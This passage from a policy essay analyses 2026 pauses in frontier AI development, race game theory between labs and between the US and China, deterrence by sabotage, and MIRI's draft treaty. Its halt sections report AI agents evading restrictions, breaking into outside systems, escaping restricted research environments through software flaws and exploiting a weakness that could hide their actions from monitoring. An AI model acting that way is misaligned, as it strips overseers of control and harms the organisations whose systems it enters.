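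The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the new promise will seldom require Anthropic to pause.

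Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all of them slow down but fears being the only one to do it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's reluctance to stop alone. He gave the example of a company that thinks superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds the system itself and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does, so that stopping alone looks like a bad choice.

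The example can also show when it would be worth stopping first in the hope that others follow. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 95 per cent (an invented figure), and let q be the probability that the rivals join in. Stopping first is better if

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

which requires q to be above about 57 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the company's belief that it is safer than its rivals. Several companies can believe this about themselves at once, and then each has a reason to continue.

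### The halts of July to September 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and, in less serious cases, at Anthropic got around their restrictions and entered systems they had no permission to use. Most of that year's pauses followed these incidents. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and later restarted some of the work.

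On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324 a few days later and named Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. The statement requested less than the 2023 one, since it did not ask anyone to stop yet. But the people making the request worked for the companies that would have to stop, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

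On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with software rewarding good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, besides the incidents, OpenAI had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. Smaller training runs continued throughout, so the halt was narrower than readers might infer from the headline of Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

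On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

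1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but he thought even one or two extra years before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him and also promised to admit evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither Altman nor Musk accepted a specific limit on the pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg of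 Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

OpenAI began its broadest halt on 20 September, after an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. A week later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a release is a much smaller step than stopping the research behind it.

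### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems, and they succeeded by finding unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restricted internet access before restarting.

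OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no official word on whether the halt was still in force. The day before the announcement, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The company said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

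On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict its data, from November to January. He said the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it is dissatisfied in January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 still to move. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that these would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

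Anthropic will also test a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

In the earlier example of an explosion with a returns parameter of 2, ten doublings of software efficiency take about 40 months. If all research stopped for 14 days after each doubling, they would take about 44 months, and if it stopped for 60 to 90 days, roughly 60 to 70 months. Anthropic's rule would delay the doublings less than this, because its staff and older models can continue working during the wait.

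On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which society could relax as safety improves. They favour measuring progress by perplexity, a statistic for how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its figures despite their commercial value. If its rivals did the same, the companies could agree on a figure at which all of them would stop. However, a model may become a much more capable agent through reinforcement learning without predicting text any better.

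| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | What continued | Whether rivals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Agents' attacks on outside systems; Astra's possible cyber risk | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Anthropic halted some of its own work |
| Anthropic, August | Followed incidents in cyber tests | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Other training | OpenAI halted some of its own work |
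| OpenAI, 20 September | Agent's access to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Security tests using agents | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model's behaviour in internal tests | Public release | No end date reported | Frontier training, from 1 October | No |
| Anthropic, November | None; stricter standards | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects; release of finished models | None reported |

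### How much of a lead the companies gave up

Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when a leading company uses its lead to work on safety. OpenAI had no clear lead in September. Two weeks before OpenAI's halt, the testing company Artificial Analysis had ranked OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models equal. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the halt, as Reuters reported, and by the end of the month that model led Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic had trained it before the halt, so the launch does not prove that training continued. But METR found that Anthropic finished training an internal model in September or October, which makes a general stop unlikely.

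Anthropic was better placed in November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If a lead of a few months means three months, Anthropic's delay used up almost half of it, and OpenAI's 11 days would have used up about an eighth. Bostrom's recurring figure of 1.3 years is about eleven times as long as Anthropic's planned delay.

The length of a company's lead also limits which safety methods it can use. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview recorded in June 2026 that a temporary pause might let developers use safer algorithms that are 2 to 10 times slower. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a method that needs twice as much compute delays a company by about four and a half months, and one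 that needs ten times as much delays it by about 15 months. A lead of a few months might be just enough for the first method but not the second, unless the company has spare chips.

Progress did not slow visibly on any public index. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, slightly more than the average since September 2024. METR found that Anthropic's pace over the year to October had roughly doubled, despite the company's summer halt. But these measurements could not have detected the halts. Astra came out before the September halt began, and at 15 points a year, 11 days of progress amounts to less than half a point and six weeks to less than two, while new models typically raise the record in irregular jumps.

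### Deliberate restraint or emergency repairs

OpenAI's September halt is good evidence that a leading company can stop its most valuable research at short notice. The company said the halt had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals kept to comparable standards. OpenAI accepted this disadvantage for 11 days while its rivals carried on, although Vinge had thought that the advantages of automation would keep everyone going even if they understood the threat.

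The company also had strong reasons to stop. Agents had broken into its research infrastructure, it later had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, and another escape could have done it serious harm. The repairs were also fairly well defined, since engineers could patch the flaws, test the patches and restart. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence would be safe, so a company that stopped over that concern would not know when to start again. The September halt shows that companies can shut down training, which some people had doubted they would do, but it is weak evidence that they would stop over a danger that has not yet hurt them.

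Anthropic's November delay is the best counterexample, since by Amodei's account the company was acting before anything went wrong. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. According to a Bulgarian news report, Actualno.com's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), the company released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, that same month, which is compatible with this suspicion. Another reader replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Dearnaley thought that the transfers of staff were a sacrifice in themselves. The transfers are better evidence than the delay, because moving more than a hundred people away from a company's main work sets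 back that work whatever its training schedule.

Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, and Anthropic had begun working with them by November. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Unless evaluators can see a company's training schedule and chip use, its rivals have no good way to tell a pause from a gap between projects, and so have little reason to pause too.

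Amodei does not regard these steps as the beginning of a longer halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Such a pause would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. If the other two reasons are enough for Amodei, he would reject a lasting halt even if it could be verified that everyone had stopped.

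His critics want much more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes a congressman who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Meanwhile, Anthropic has new obligations that weigh against slowing down. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and its new shareholders will expect a return. The company did warn them that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

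### The argument that fewer than ten people could slow AI

Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people could probably slow frontier work if they agreed to, among them the heads of the leading companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. Few organisations can train the most advanced models and each has someone in charge, so he thinks coordination is less hopeless than it would be among an enormous, impersonal crowd. The 2026 halts partly support this, since OpenAI's management stopped the company's most important training without a law or a treaty.

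He also thinks that a halt would do less harm than people fear. Businesses have only begun to learn how to use existing models, so he expects the models of June 2026 to provide years of economic growth even if all new training stopped. He said people would still be getting better at using them after ten years. He accepts that stronger models would bring larger benefits, but would rather have the time to work on safety. Growth from existing models would offset the world's losses from a halt more than it would offset the losses of a company that stopped while its competitors sold something better.

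Irving knows that the few people on his list have not agreed. He said that no laboratory head wants to hear the argument for stopping alone, and that they want only steps that others take with them. A meeting of so few people is easy to arrange, but each of them would still lose as much if another cheated. A chief executive also cannot promise much for a company whose board can replace him.

The list of people who would have to agree to a halt may also grow. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and the compute needed to match a given capability keeps falling. Ten people could perhaps have stopped the most advanced training in 2026, but they could not have stopped everyone who might later repeat it with fewer chips. Irving expects superintelligence within about two or three years but allows that it could take 10 to 20. If it comes soon, the most advanced companies will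 probably build it, and an agreement among their leaders would cover most of the danger, but many more people will have to agree if it takes 20 years.

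## The United States and China: reasons to race and reasons to stop

Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state might build superintelligence first is mainly a fear about China, and many opponents of a halt share it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping alone would hand China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

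Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before attacking it. It has four premises:

1. Developers can soon build AI that matches the best people at every intellectual task.
2. A state that controls such AI while others do not can overpower them, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
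4. A rival is racing for it or soon will be.

If all four are true, a government that stops alone gains little safety, because its rival can still lose control of a superintelligence. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate the country that stopped. Both governments therefore keep developing superintelligence.

### The model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the first formal model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

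A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team does not care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

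se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance is 80 per cent. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win without reducing safety, so it has less to lose by reducing it.

If all the teams know each other's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to lower its own to s − Δ. It will do so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is what letting the leader win is worth to it when the enmity between teams is e. The leader can therefore stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e. If the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 1, the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

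In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the greatest risks. With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

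In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. Less enmity and fewer teams also lower the risk in these cases, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. The risk also falls if skill counts for more than risk-taking. When µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 2, two bitter enemies who know nothing about their capabilities take every precaution.

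In this model, each team chooses its safety level once, and somebody always finishes the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms change speed or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is an ongoing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms race if this risk is low and hold back if it is high, while at intermediate levels either outcome can persist.

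Suppose, for example, that joint progress at full speed raises both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year and that safety advances half as fast. Slowing to the pace of safety would cut that growth by 10 percentage points, so both firms are better off holding back if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year. They may still race if each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break a joint slowdown. This seems to contradict the earlier model because teams there can respond only by cutting their own safety, which makes them more dangerous when they know a rival is close. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can instead resume work as soon as a rival does, so they can hold off as long as they would find out quickly.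 The model was built for profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

### A game between two states

Suppose two equally matched states can each race or halt. Each values winning the race at 1, a joint halt at 0.6, losing the race at 0.3 and a catastrophe at 0. If one state races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race that avoids catastrophe is worth 0.65 to each on average. All these numbers are invented. The table shows one state's expected result under two beliefs about the risk of catastrophe.

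| Believed risk of catastrophe | Own choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if one races, 30% if both do | Halt | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| | Race | 0.8 | 0.455 |
| 50% if one races, 60% if both do | Halt | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| | Race | 0.5 | 0.26 |

At the lower risks, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.455 each, although both would prefer the 0.6 they would get if both halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma that defenders of racing have in mind. Promises to halt do not help, since each state would gain by breaking them.

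At the higher risks, a state still does best to race if its rival races, but it no longer gains by racing if its rival halts. A joint halt can therefore last without punishment as long as each state expects the other to keep it. A state should halt if it thinks its rival is more than about 52 per cent likely to halt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this situation a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

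The change happens once a state believes that racing alone carries a risk above 40 per cent. It can happen at a lower risk if a catastrophe is much worse than losing. If a state values catastrophe at −1 instead of 0, racing alone at a 20 per cent risk is worth 0.6, the same as a joint halt. A government that rates extinction below −1 would halt at that risk if it trusted its rival to halt too.

Both governments have to see the danger, however. If Washington believes the higher risks and Beijing the lower ones, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race too. Evidence that convinced only one side would not lead that side to stop unless it thought the risk was very high. If the risk from a rival racing alone were 50 per cent, the risk from both racing would have to exceed about 77 per cent before a state did better by stopping while its rival continued.

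Roussel and colleagues analyse a more detailed version in which one state is ahead and neither knows whether anyone can build superintelligence. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two are almost level. A state with a clear lead may prefer to stop while the other races to overtake it. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a halt easier to sustain, because neither state can count on winning. They conclude that a moratorium could serve both states' interests if they feared losing control enough, though the range of conditions for this currently appears limited. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which supports the prohibition.

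The value of winning is also disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build such AI would dominate the others, since a rival a few months behind might have systems nearly as good or might steal the leader's model weights. In their version of the game, this doubt is enough to remove any advantage from racing when the rival holds back. They add that expecting a race can help cause one. If the United States races because it expects China to, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too.

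*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner power over every army in the world, nuclear-armed rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They would be less likely to attack if they could keep up by stealing its secrets, but then the race would not produce a decisive lead. A system that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous to lose control of.

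### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks could restrain both sides. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They reason that a state that builds superintelligence can dominate its rivals if it keeps control, and that they may all die if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a motive to disable the project, first covertly and as a last resort by attacking data centres, and a state that expects this has little reason to start.

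In the two-state game, the threat of sabotage can make a joint halt better than racing even when both governments think superintelligence is fairly safe. At a 20 per cent risk, racing against a rival that halts is worth 0.8. If the rival's sabotage would succeed with probability d, and a sabotaged state ends up with 0.4, racing is worth 0.8(1 − d) + 0.4d. This is less than the 0.6 from a joint halt if d is above one half. Each state has to believe that the other can detect a project and would act against it, but does not have to trust the other's good intentions.

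Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this is already the default, because data centres are hard to defend and burying them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and that nobody could verify compliance. They want states to explain in advance how they would respond, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat alone might be enough if it led countries to police their own projects.

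The main danger is war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may make projects much harder to sabotage covertly, which would leave only the threat of military strikes. A government might then strike because it wrongly believed that a secret project was close to success. The threat will also fail to deter a leader who doesn't think superintelligence is possible or doesn't expect a rival to risk war over it.

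Red lines are also harder to draw for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Companies improve their models gradually, and METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate its pace. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside when ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance.

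Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence, even if it works, to slow progress only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without large, targetable data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves claim only that a stalemate may postpone superintelligence.

### What the two governments did in 2026

President Trump opposed slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote him declaring in September "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Axios reported that he thought AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, though leading executives were urging caution.

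The same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could make it easier to check a future slowdown, but the measures concern how companies supervise their work and do not limit its speed.

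Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which is separate from the accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In the order, he tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. Its definition of the term, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, is the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name covers far more than machines that greatly exceed human ability. Trump also asks his science adviser to propose a new legal definition. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the name change was meant to improve the technology's public image. In a poll the newspaper cites, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

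The name of the new US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is misleading. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to the dialogue and to a channel for communicating about incidents, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to the White House, they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The talks therefore concern AI in general, and an official who refers to "super intelligence" may not mean superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

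Officials had held talks on AI to prepare for the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid and constructive. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said officials had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). The site added that the White House document did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or which agencies would run it.

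Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

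Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. That month Bessent told an audience at the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue now existed. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions no limit on development and no results from a November round.

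An incident channel cannot stop a race, but it could provide some of the conditions for cooperation in the two-state game. If each government learns promptly about the other's accidents, their beliefs about the risk may move closer together. A government that reports an embarrassing failure also gives its rival a reason to trust its later reports. However, either side can stay silent about an incident that would reveal how advanced its models are, which is the information both governments would most need for a joint slowdown.

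### Whether China is racing

Most of the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not in an all-out race for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". A 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, looked at public statements, investment and the concentration of resources and found no support for the idea that China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between countries and developers publish many advanced models, which they would not expect in a true race. They wrote in 2025, before the worst incidents and the faster progress of 2026. Arab48 reports that China has stressed the need for human oversight of advanced systems.

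The main evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is Alibaba's roadmap, which shows that a large Chinese company wants to build it, as several American companies do. But a company's ambitions are not a national programme, and treating the roadmap as Chinese policy would be like treating OpenAI's plans as American policy. Still, the Chinese government has considerable power over its companies, and it has chosen to let Alibaba pursue this goal.

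The lack of public evidence of a secret Chinese project is also weaker reassurance than it seems, since the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme. A secret training project on the scale of the leading American ones would be harder to hide, because it would need a large part of China's scarce advanced chips. This scarcity, which American export controls have worsened, may explain some of China's restraint. If so, that restraint could disappear once China had more chips.

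People who argue that no state will stop because its rival will not can accept most of this. They need only show that China would keep developing AI after the United States stopped, and McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An American halt might even encourage China to continue, as in the case Roussel and colleagues describe, where the weaker state races to overtake a leader that has paused. Even if China caught up, it might not get much further, because it would have no stronger American models to learn from. China's behaviour while it is behind is little evidence of what it would do with a chance to lead, and neither government has tested the other by offering a joint halt.

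## Draft agreements for a verified international halt

Two research groups have detailed what an offer of a joint halt could contain. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan that would let AI improve under American and Chinese supervision until it matches the best human experts. Development would then stop until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe.

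### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal, on 22 October 2025, before either design appeared. The statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to measure the consensus.

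The signatories differ widely in politics and profession. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) adds the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and the total later passed 50,000.

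The institute's own poll found that only 5 per cent of Americans favoured rapid, unregulated development, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*. In a separate poll that the Future of Life Institute cites, nearly 70 per cent of American voters thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important, and Republicans were as likely as voters in general to think so. These results show support for rules but are weaker evidence of support for a ban, since someone who wants AI companies supervised may still want them to build superintelligence.

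### MIRI's draft treaty

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argued that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a worldwide ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the articles of a treaty that could enact such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty.

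The treaty sets its limits by training compute:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
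- Models that existed before the treaty may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a new one like the best of them. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about three times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and training another model took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 460 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

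Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to register them and keep them in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the training limits, and when authorities could expect to have found them all:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | All such clusters registered by |
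|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The threshold of 16 is low enough that an unregistered owner would need two years to exceed the main limit. The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to find and consolidate every registrable cluster, but this timetable allows two years for the smallest, so governments would miss the treaty's deadline even if everything went as its drafters expect.

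Better algorithms would weaken the training limit. If they improved threefold a year, then after about five and a half years developers could match the model that took 460 times the limit while staying within the limit. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. An international office would classify each restricted topic as prohibited or permitted under monitoring, and governments could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited ones.

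To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But they estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and some of them could learn the rest.

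The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Any member state could request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, making the provision weakest against the two countries most able to cheat.

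Enforcement depends less on the council, because the treaty allows a state to act alone if it has credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence. It should begin with sanctions and diplomacy where there is time, but may go on to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate. This resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, with written rules and inspectors added.

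A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

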